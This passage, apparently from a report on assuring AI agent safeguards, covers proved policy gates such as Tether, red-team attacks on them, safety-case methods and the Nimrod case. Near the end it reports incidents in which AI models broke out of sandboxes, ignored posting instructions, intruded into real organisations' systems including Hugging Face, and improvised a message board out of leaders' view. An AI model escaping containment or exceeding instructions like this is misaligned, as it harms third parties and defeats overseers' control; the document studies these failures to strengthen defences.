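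Trail of Bits stresses that the fault is not in the kernel. The false proof depends on the extra axiom that `native_decide` introduces, which appears in Lean's list of axioms, so a reader who checks that list can reject the proof. *PerMIT*, for example, uses Lean 4.31.0, an affected version, but its list shows that the main theorems don't rely on compiled answers. Its automatic scenarios also rely on Lean's evaluator. *Beyond Natural Language* similarly uses the shortcut only in some of its private examples.

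The list of axioms helps less when a gate runs compiled Lean code. A theorem about such a gate covers the logical definition of each function, but the office machine runs the compiled version. If the two differ for some input, the gate can misbehave even though its theorem is true and its axiom list contains nothing suspect. This fault would matter only if the gate tried to read text at an enormous position, perhaps because an attacker could supply the number. It would be sensible to fuzz the compiled gate and compare its answers with those of the logical definition.

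Several groups have written independent versions of the kernel, including two in Rust and one in Lean, to guard against errors in the kernel itself. Lean's developers point out that a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. This is differential testing applied to proof checkers. It would probably not have caught the fault that Trail of Bits found, because the false statement entered the proof as an axiom and every kernel accepts axioms.

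### A proved policy engine that depends on an unproved step

*Tether* applies several of these methods to one working system. Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google, built the system for AI agents that run commands in a terminal. A gate for such an agent can't rely on a command's text, because one line may start a script that reads files and contacts other machines.

Tether therefore runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds its outgoing network requests. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, and infers from them a sequence of simple actions, such as read, copy and upload. A policy engine written in Lean then decides whether to allow these actions. If the engine allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

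The engine keeps a label for every file. When a command copies file $s$ to file $d$, the new label of $d$ is

$$\sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \text{loc}(d)$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the label of $s$, $\text{loc}(d)$ is the label of the folder that holds $d$, and $\sqcup$ gives the mildest label that is at least as strict as both. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies the salary list over the report, and gives the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report now has the salary list's label. The label would follow the text through any number of further copies. A copy that a colleague made on another machine could still lack it.

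The Lean proofs show that, under any policy, adding rules cannot override a refusal, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. For the 24-rule policy they used in their experiments, the researchers also proved seven further properties that hold for runs of any length. One is that an agent that starts without data labelled secret never receives any. An AI model helped to write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

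In the policy as printed, two of the seven properties do not restrict the agent until somebody fills in their host lists for a task. One property forbids sending data to any host on a blocklist, and the other restricts the agent to local hosts, the application's own services and hosts on a declared list. The blocklist is empty by default, and the declared list has a wildcard that matches every host. Other rules still limit where sensitive data can go.

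None of these proofs covers the step that infers what a command did. If that step misses a copy, the engine has the wrong label for a file and may allow an upload it should refuse. To avoid missing copies, Tether assumes that when a program reads one file and later writes another, the contents moved from the first to the second, even if the program wrote something unrelated.

The researchers fuzzed this step with a test program that first generates a random plan for moving data, such as from the salary list to a temporary file and then to the report. The program derives the actions Tether should infer directly from this plan. For each move, it then picks one of Linux's many ways to copy data. It runs the resulting script, and Tether infers the actions. The engine processes the expected and inferred actions under the same policy, and the test program compares the verdicts and final labels.

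A difference means the inference step misread the script. The method can't expose a way of moving data that nobody put into the test program. The paper also doesn't state how many cases the fuzzer ran, so its clean results can't support a numerical bound.

The researchers also had an AI agent try to get past the complete system in a simple artificial environment. The agent had up to 15 rounds for each of ten tasks, some aimed at sending out protected data and others at changing protected files. The fuzzing and these attacks revealed gaps in the inference step, including a type of file link it had missed. Over three versions of Tether, the attacks' success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. The final figure covers at most 150 rounds, so even if the rounds had been independent, it would rule out only success rates above about 2 per cent.

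### What Tether's 100 per cent covers

For the main evaluation, the researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contained only ordinary work, and others also contained a hidden harmful task. For comparison, the researchers used Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which an AI model reviews commands. They tested it both with its default rules and with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

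| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
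| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks. If these had been drawn independently from the attacks it will meet in use, the result would rule out miss rates above about 0.9 per cent. But they were less varied than such a sample would be. MonitoringBenchHonest has only four harmful tasks, so many of its 199 attack runs pursued the same goal.

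The choice of runs limits the result more severely. The researchers kept only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and had effects that Tether could trace and model. They left out runs that they could not replay to the end, that needed services they could not imitate, or that used databases or programs left running in the background. They also left out attacks whose harm lies in the meaning of a change, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

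Let $c$ be the share of attacks that fall within Tether's scope, and $r$ the share of the others that it stops. If it stops every attack within its scope, the overall share it stops is

$$c + (1-c)\,r$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $r = 0$, for example, a perfect score within scope would mean 70 per cent overall. The true values for a working agent are unknown, but the part outside the scope is not small. The researchers report that 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs require a person or an AI model to read what the agent wrote. In another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent respectively, Tether could detect the use of a database or a background program and block it or ask the user, but it doesn't model what happens inside them.

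A policy of blocking every database and background program would also stop legitimate work. Tether's false-block rates don't include that lost work, because the researchers filtered the ordinary runs in the same way as the attacks. The rates may also be low because the researchers developed the policy by trying it on benchmark runs and revising it until it no longer blocked too much ordinary work. They set each task's labels without using information about the hidden harmful tasks, but a fair estimate of false blocks would still need ordinary runs that weren't used in the revisions.

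Of the 74 false blocks, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and seven involved undeclared hosts. A cautious firm might want a gate to stop at least some of these. The other 17 followed commands that opened secret or sensitive files, for example while searching the whole disk. Tether treated the files as read and blocked what the agent tried next. The researchers consider this a basic limit of monitoring through system calls, which show that a program opened a file but not whether it used the contents.

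The comparison with Auto Mode also covers only runs that Tether could model, so it doesn't show how many of the excluded attacks Auto Mode would have caught. On the runs it covers, the AI judge missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because it could not tell from the command line what the scripts would do. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the written policy made about a third as many false blocks as Tether. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding AI classifiers to Tether to catch harmful changes that break no rule about files or networks, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifiers being right.

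## How the rows add up to a claim of safety

Suppose every row for the office gate has a mechanism and a test that would fail without it, and a few rows also have a proof. The firm still has to argue from these rows that the gate is safe enough to use.

### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

*CAP 760* (2010), guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, puts claims, arguments and evidence in the last of seven steps. By then the analysts have described the system, listed its hazards, estimated how severe and how likely the consequences are, evaluated the risk and set requirements to reduce it.

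Many engineers draw the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). As Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, explain, GSN puts claims in rectangles, strategies for arguing in parallelograms and evidence in circles. An arrow from a claim to its support means "because", and a diamond marks a claim that needs further development. Another common notation, claims–arguments–evidence, does the same job with fewer kinds of box. Written out as text, the diagram for the office gate might look like this:

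- G1, the top claim: the chance that the gate lets a forbidden action through in a year of use is at most 3 per cent.
  - Context: this version of the gate, the firm's three rules, and its present mail and file tools.
  - Strategy: argue over the listed failure vectors, then over whatever could make that argument fail.
    - G2: the gate handles every listed vector. Evidence: the tests and proofs in the rows.
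    - G3: the list is sufficient. Evidence: lists from two teams that started from different material, and attacks by testers who had seen neither list.
    - G4: the mechanisms do not undo one another. Evidence: a review of every pair that shares data, and tests with all the mechanisms switched on.
    - G5: the assumptions behind the tests and proofs hold in use. Evidence: tests of each assumption on the installed system.

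The rows support only G2, so the argument should not stop there. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York. Kelly had seen diagrams that stated that all identified hazards were acceptably mitigated and then referred the reader to a hazard log, although the real argument was less straightforward.

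G4 is easy to forget because each mechanism can pass its own tests. Suppose the firm adds a watchdog, a small program that restarts the gate within seconds of a crash. The watchdog works, and gate A's mail count has a proof. But if gate A keeps its count only in memory, every restart resets the count to zero and the agent can send a second mail. Similarly, if the gate logs the full text of every mail it blocks so that a manager can look for false blocks, the log may contain an unlabelled copy of the salary list.

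Schneider's finding that several monitors can work together safely doesn't exclude this, because it concerns monitors that only rule out runs, and the watchdog also changes the gate's records. Twenty mechanisms make 190 pairs, but most pairs share nothing, so the reviewers can concentrate on those in which one mechanism writes something the other reads.

G5 often depends on people who have never seen the safety case. Gate A's proof assumes that no other tool can send mail. A mail administrator who is unaware of that assumption could give the calendar tool permission to send invitations.

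### The sum of the rows

Let $p_i$ be the probability that listed vector $i$ lets a forbidden action through within a year, and $p_u$ the probability that some unlisted vector does. If harm, for the moment, just means that a forbidden action goes ahead, it requires at least one vector to succeed, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i + p_u$$

This is the union bound, which doesn't require the vectors to be independent. A year in which two of them succeed counts twice in the sum, so overlap can only make the total too high. Shared causes still matter when the firm estimates $p_i$ for a row with two mechanisms.

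With 20 rows at 0.1 per cent each, the listed part is at most 2 per cent. If the firm puts $p_u$ at 1 per cent, the total is the 3 per cent in G1. Making every listed row ten times safer would only reduce the total to 1.2 per cent, because no test of a listed row lowers $p_u$.

The firm can reduce $p_u$ by looking in new places and dealing with what it finds. Broad mechanisms also reduce it, such as refusing every network connection except the gate's own, which closes paths that nobody thought of. The overlap between two teams' lists can suggest how many vectors are missing, but not how likely they are to succeed, so the 1 per cent remains a judgement.

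If a row's bound is 0.1 per cent and its vector comes up ten times a year, the failure rate per attempt must be at most 0.01 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 29,956 passes with no failures. But a row that is worse than its bound can still have up to a 5 per cent chance of passing all its tests. If all 20 rows were slightly worse than their bounds and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass all its tests is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent requires 99.75 per cent confidence in each row, which takes twice as many passes.

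Figures for the rows about attackers cannot be calculated this way, because nobody knows how often attackers will try or how skilled they will be. The sum therefore mixes measurements with opinions. Doubts about the supporting claims also add up, so an assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of G2 to G5 could have up to 20 per cent doubt that all four are true.

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an argument that are more elaborate than the union bound. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. Their proponents usually supported them with an example that produced a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. The union bound is at least simple enough that a reader can see which numbers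 are guesses.

### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and colleagues don't try to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. Their method, now called eliminative argumentation, builds on Francis Bacon's idea that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that people have eliminated reasons to doubt it. They call these reasons defeaters and distinguish three types, which would apply to the deletion rule like this:

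| Type of defeater | Doubt about the deletion rule | What would remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim has a counterexample | The agent can delete a new file that has taken an approved file's name | A test that swaps the files after approval |
| Undermining: the evidence may be invalid | The testers ran last month's version of the gate | A check that the tested and installed programs are identical |
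| Undercutting: the evidence may be sound but not enough | Every file name in the tests used plain letters | Tests with accented letters |

On this view, a passed test matters only for the doubt it removes, so passing a thousand more tests with plain file names would not reduce the doubt about accented letters.

The researchers give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that contain no user errors. They refine the general doubts into six specific ones and eliminate four. The remaining two are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users and that the conditions may not have been typical. They write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability, though it is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with probability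 in the usual sense.

Their diagram also includes the doubt that the analysts may have missed a relevant design error. This doubt corresponds to $p_u$ in the keypad example, and it remains even after the doubts already on the list are removed.

The count gives every defeater the same weight, though some matter more than others. A gate at 19|20 could have a strong safety case if the remaining doubt is whether the log's clock is accurate, but a very weak one if the doubt is whether a second tool can send mail. The count also depends on how finely people divide their doubts. If the keypad's analysts split one eliminated doubt into three, 4|6 would become 6|8 without any new evidence.

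Goodenough and colleagues partly accept this. They say they care mainly about the remaining doubts, and leave it to people to decide whether those matter enough to justify more work. The list of remaining doubts is therefore much more useful than the count, and a firm shouldn't set a pass mark such as 18|20.

### Assurance 2.0

In their approach, Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a more demanding goal of "indefeasible" confidence, meaning confidence both that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess this from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, dialectical examination (a search for objections) and residual risk.

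Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) build arguments from a small set of standard blocks to make the logic easier to check. A decomposition block divides a claim into parts, as G1 divides into G2 to G5, and the writer has to justify that the parts together establish the whole. A concretion block replaces a vague claim, such as "salaries stay confidential", with an exact one, such as the rule about outside mail after a confidential read. A substitution block carries a claim from one thing to another, for example from the tested gate to the installed one. An evidence incorporation block connects a test result to a claim about what it shows. Calculation blocks deal with numerical claims. A row that goes straight from a test log to "safe" leaves out several of these steps, so a reviewer can't challenge them.

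The search for objections also uses defeaters. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), a defeater can have its own argument that confirms or refutes the doubt, and that argument can face further defeaters. Refuted defeaters stay on record to help later reviewers. Assurance 2.0 builds a positive argument and then challenges it with defeaters. The paper calls eliminative argumentation "a contrary approach" because it tries to refute every reason why the top claim could be false.

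Some doubts will remain. For instance, the firm may never be sure that every file has the right label. Assurance 2.0 treats such doubts as residual risks, and the assessors have to judge whether they are small enough to accept. Indefeasible confidence may be a realistic goal for gate A's mail count, which is a small program with a proof. It is hard to see how anyone could reach it for G3, since that would mean being sure that no important vector is missing.

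### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire started in a bay that held both fuel pipes and a duct carrying very hot air. According to *Risk management* in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the duct carried air between engines so that the crew could restart them in flight. It ran along the bottom of the bay, where leaking fuel could collect. Haddon-Cave blamed the manufacturer's design decisions to fit the duct in about 1969, add more hot-air equipment in 1979, and make air-to-air refuelling permanent in 1989. He concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.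 The 1989 change had added a new source of fuel next to an ignition source that was already 20 years old, which illustrates why G4 needs its own evidence.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave says the manufacturer took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds.

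BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". These percentages can't be added because the groups overlapped. H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much was open. The project team then closed the remaining hazards on what he called a "manifestly inadequate" basis, and rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. According to Army Technology, George Baber, who had led the project team, later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

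So the list contained H73, the hazard that most likely destroyed the aircraft. The failure was in G2, because nobody had properly assessed that hazard or provided a mechanism against it. The safety case also didn't address the bay's lack of a fire suppression system.

Better evidence was available. Another Nimrod's hot-air duct had ruptured in November 2004. A chapter of the review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association, says that managers did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. Leak counts were also unreliable. Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark* (2008), a news agency report on the website of the families' solicitors, says that an earlier figure of 111 leaks since the crash covered only the tanks inside the fuselage.

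The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an assessor who knows only that an aircraft has flown for 30 years without a failure can give it only a 50% chance of flying another 30 without one. The Nimrod had also changed during its 30 years.

BAE Systems replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This reply has some merit because most of the wreckage had disappeared, although British and American investigators supported the official explanation. The criticism of the safety case holds whatever caused the fire, because the hazards were unresolved.

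For the office gate, a comparable share of open rows would be eight out of 20. The sum would then be 1.2 per cent for the 12 closed rows plus eight unknown numbers. Calling the case "60 per cent complete" would not show whether the worst vector was among those eight. The firm should therefore list the open rows in the safety case, worst first, and have someone independent read the evidence for the closed ones.

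Haddon-Cave also found that safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended shorter ones, called "risk cases", which operators would help to write. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases.

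### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed STPA, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). This means that people look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. For instance, the programmer who built the approval check is likely to test it on the wrong deletions it was designed to catch. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) compares how regulators decide whether a system is safe enough and what evidence they require.

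The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* similarly criticizes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so, and cites the Nimrod.

Leveson also thinks a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the developer's way of thinking instead of acting as an adversary, according to Andrew Rae's summary in *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on a system safety mailing list. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias.

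Two posts in a related discussion, both headed *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, take the reply further. One (2014) accepts that people may wrongly judge a system safe more often under a safety-case regime than when they must tick off specific precautions, but objects to calling the reason "confirmation bias". It adds that a bad argument doesn't make a system unsafe, since many systems with poor safety cases work acceptably. The other says that companies submit the same cases for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors treat them alike.

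These replies rest on professional experience, not measured accident rates, so they can't settle which regime works better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers always write safety cases at the end. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

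One remedy is to turn the bias toward finding faults. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes adding eliminative argumentation to GSN diagrams, so that engineers argue that the system is unsafe. The company sells safety-related software, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the method works, but a firm could easily copy the idea. A reviewer could write down doubts about each row before seeing the test results, and the firm could reward testers for finding failures rather than for passes.

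### What standards accept as evidence

Some regulators leave the choice of evidence fairly open. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (2007) allows a safety case to contain factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information. Technical standards for software are usually more specific.

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, assigns software a level from A to E by how serious a failure would be, and sets objectives for each level. Developers have to trace tests to requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets them meet some of these objectives with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the developers must justify every assumption. They still have to run tests on the target computer. Gate A's proof could therefore replace some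 tests of its counting logic, but not the tests that show the compiled gate works on the office machine.

IEC 61508-3, a general standard for safety-related software, has four integrity levels and recommends techniques for each. It recommends formal proof more strongly at higher levels, alongside testing and other analysis. Under some conditions, it also accepts a record of past use as "proven in use" evidence, but the second *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* post calls the requirements for this evidence weak. People can infer too much from a good record, as they did from the Nimrod's 30 years of flying.

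The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, suits a gate in that its evaluators search for vulnerabilities as an attacker would. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it takes. At the top assurance level, the developer must also provide formal descriptions of the security policy and design and prove that they correspond, but need not prove the code itself correct.

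None of these standards would by itself make the office gate's rules adequate. A certificate applies to stated requirements in a stated environment, so the gate can be certified without a rule about mail between colleagues if the firm never asks for one.

### From "no forbidden action" to "no harm"

So far harm has meant a forbidden action. A firm actually cares about people losing money, privacy or more, and the agent can cause such losses without breaking a rule. With this wider meaning of harm, the bound needs another term:

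$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i + p_u + P(\text{harm without a forbidden action})$$

The office agent might mail the accountant a wrong figure, causing the firm to pay the wrong amount of tax. It might delete a file after getting valid approval, and the manager might then discover that it was the only copy. Neither action is forbidden, so even a perfect gate would allow both.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, aims to bring this last term into the proof. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proposal allows different degrees of rigour in each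 part.

For the office agent, the specification might be that no outsider learns anyone's salary. The world model would then have to cover what people do with the files they receive. For example, a colleague who is entitled to the salary list can forward it from a private account, and nobody has an exact model of how that colleague will behave.

Andrew Dickson makes this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the AI threats people worry about most involve physical and biological processes that nobody can model or measure accurately enough in the near term. Supporters can answer that a bound based on an imperfect model is still useful if the model's errors are small and known. That answer works better for some agents than others. Engineers can measure and model a cooling system's temperature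 quite well, so a proof that an agent's pump commands never overheat the system could be informative. But a proof about whether a secret will spread through an office would depend mostly on guesses about people.

The more practical choice for the office gate is to forbid more actions, so that less harm can happen within the rules. For example, the rules could require a manager's approval before any outside mail is sent. This reduces the last term only if the manager reads the mails carefully, and it also adds delays and false blocks.

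### The 2026 debate on safety cases for AI models

A safety case for a whole AI model needs the same kinds of claim, but its developers have no short list of rules to start from. Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but then drop much of the method that made them useful there. If they are right, the record of those industries is weak evidence for the AI versions.

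The critique's main complaint is that many of the proposed safety cases assess whether a model is safe to deploy only once it is finished, and rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Under the critique's proposal, a case would also cover choices about training data and methods. A gate's builders can meet this demand more easily, because they choose every mechanism and can record the reason for it.

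Feakins and colleagues also object to gaps in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why it is enough. They ask who decides which harms count, since some proposals consider only losses of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They also note that none of the work on AI safety cases they cite had gone through formal peer review.

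Their GSN example starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It divides this claim into two hazards, a model that only appears to share its developers' aims and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each hazard has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They present these as two of many possible hazards, so the example illustrates how to argue about listed hazards but leaves out the harder problem of arguing that the list is sufficient.

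According to the critique, formal methods may not be able to handle large neural networks. This concern doesn't apply to a small gate written in ordinary code, but it does apply to any AI judge the gate uses.

Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as a version of the old complaint about "paper safety", and reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod shows that Greenblatt's worry is reasonable, since having an engineer examine the bay was more important than recording hazard H73 in a document.

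In its September 2026 post, OpenAI calls for documentation during training, well before anyone decides whether to deploy, which partly addresses the complaint about timing. But this documentation is not a full safety case, because it can list the known risks and the controls against them, as the rows for the office gate do, without arguing that the list is sufficient or that the controls work together.

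## How the list is kept true as systems change

A safety case applies to one version of a gate, with particular tools, on a particular machine. The firm with the office agent will change some of these within months. Once an administrator adds a rule or the vendor replaces the AI model, earlier test results may no longer apply.

### Which evidence expires

A simple rule covers most changes. Each test result and proof comes with a list of everything it depends on. When one of those things changes, the row reopens until someone has rerun the test or rechecked the proof. If nobody knows whether a result depends on the thing that changed, the firm assumes that it does. For the office gate, the rule works out roughly like this:

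| What changes | Evidence that expires | What to rerun or reprove |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Tests and proofs about the old rules, and figures on false blocks | Reprove the theorems about this policy, rerun every row's tests, and check that legitimate workflows still go through |
| A tool | Tests that used the old version, and assumptions about what tools can do | Rerun those tests, including the ones with misleading error reports, and attempt each forbidden result through the new version |
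| The AI model | Rates based on calls the old model proposed, and results of attacks on the whole system | Sample the new model's calls, repeat the attacks, and retest any judge that uses the model |
| The host environment | Tests of restarts, storage and network access, and proofs that assume a certain processor or configuration | Rerun the tests on the new machine, check the proofs' assumptions, and compare the compiled gate with its model again |
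| The use | Estimates of how often each vector arises and how much harm it does | Redo the list of failure vectors and the sum of the rows |

Some evidence remains valid when a system changes. Gate A's proof covers every sequence of calls, so a new AI model doesn't affect it. Tether's general theorems still hold if the policy changes, but the seven properties specific to its 24-rule policy would need new proofs. For workflows, *Agenra*'s checks on policy revisions can replace some of the retesting.

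A new model can make the firm less safe even if the gate works as before. If the model retries after each refusal, so that a failure vector comes up 1,000 times a year instead of ten, a row's yearly chance of failing rises from, say, 0.1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes similar decisions on a larger scale. After a security incident in July, the company paused some work in its research clusters and examined each workload before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, whereas for less capable models it required monitoring only during training and evaluation.

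A vendor can replace a model without notice and keep the same name. The firm should therefore also give each result an expiry date and rerun the quick tests every night.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI used a more persistent model under controls that had worked for its predecessors. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

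In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The project it was working on asked contributors to post to a public GitHub page, and the model did that instead, after spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that step, so their runs had shown little about how well the sandbox would hold against a more persistent one. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved, and controls that judged one action at a time missed it.

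OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

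The post gives no counts, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. OpenAI also notes that a replay may not produce the same bad action again, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay in which the bad action doesn't recur is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works. Testers of a gate can avoid this problem by saving the exact call and the recorded state, then sending that call straight to the gate.

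### When "no internet access" was only an assumption

Two sets of incidents that became known in the same month show what can happen when people rely on an assumption about the host environment. In both, AI models were attempting cybersecurity exercises with reduced safeguards so that evaluators could measure what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic's Claude models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt could not enforce the assumption that there was no internet access, but a short test before each run would have revealed the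 open connection. The test would try to contact an outside address and pass only if the attempt failed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Under its new guidance, evaluators must verify that configuration before every evaluation. They are also asked to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts. If the configuration is wrong, an instruction still applies, but a statement of fact can be false and mislead the model. In the July account, Anthropic said the models had mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

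Anthropic's search for incidents also depended on an assumption about which runs had internet access. It first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. That incident had gone undetected for about seven months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained that the earliest incident known at the time went undetected for roughly three months, and that the review began only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

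OpenAI's case was different because the company had tested and validated its sandbox, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it could reach a shared, internet-connected service for installing software. The assumption that agents could use this service only to install software failed when they found previously unknown flaws in it and reached the internet. In July, they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

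OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. After an outage on 5 July, its security team opened an incident, blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed, but by 8 July agents had regained internet access. In late May, an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board the agents had improvised.

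The office gate could develop the same weakness. According to its first row, nothing leaves the agent's machine except through the gate. Suppose an administrator later lets the machine fetch updates from a company server that is connected to the internet. A test that tries to contact an outside address directly would still pass, so the testers need to try every service the machine can reach. Even then, they could miss a flaw nobody knows about. OpenAI's revised design is meant to keep a single compromised service from giving an agent access to the internet.

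### From an incident to a new row

Suppose the office agent reads the salary list and then uses the calendar tool to invite the outside accountant to a meeting, with three salaries in the description. The firm can turn this incident into a row in five steps:

1. **Record.** Save the sequence of calls, the gate's decisions, the file labels, the version of every component and a copy of what left the firm.
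2. **Class of failure.** Describe the failure without the details of this case. Here, a tool that the gate doesn't treat as mail sent text to an outsider.
3. **Mechanism.** Decide whether a mechanism failed or was missing. The mail rule worked as written, but the proof and the tests assumed that no other tool could send mail, and nothing enforced that assumption.
4. **Reproduction.** Replay the calls on a copy of the old gate and confirm that the invitation leaves. It should not leave the repaired gate, while an invitation to a colleague inside the firm should still go through.
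5. **Generalisation.** Test other members of the class, such as file-sharing notices and comments that the system forwards by email. Somebody who hasn't seen the repair should write these tests, and the programmer shouldn't see them until the repair is finished.

If the repaired gate stops the calendar invitation but lets the file-sharing notice out, the programmer has fixed that incident but not the class of failure. The team should also look for other places with the same gap. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident.

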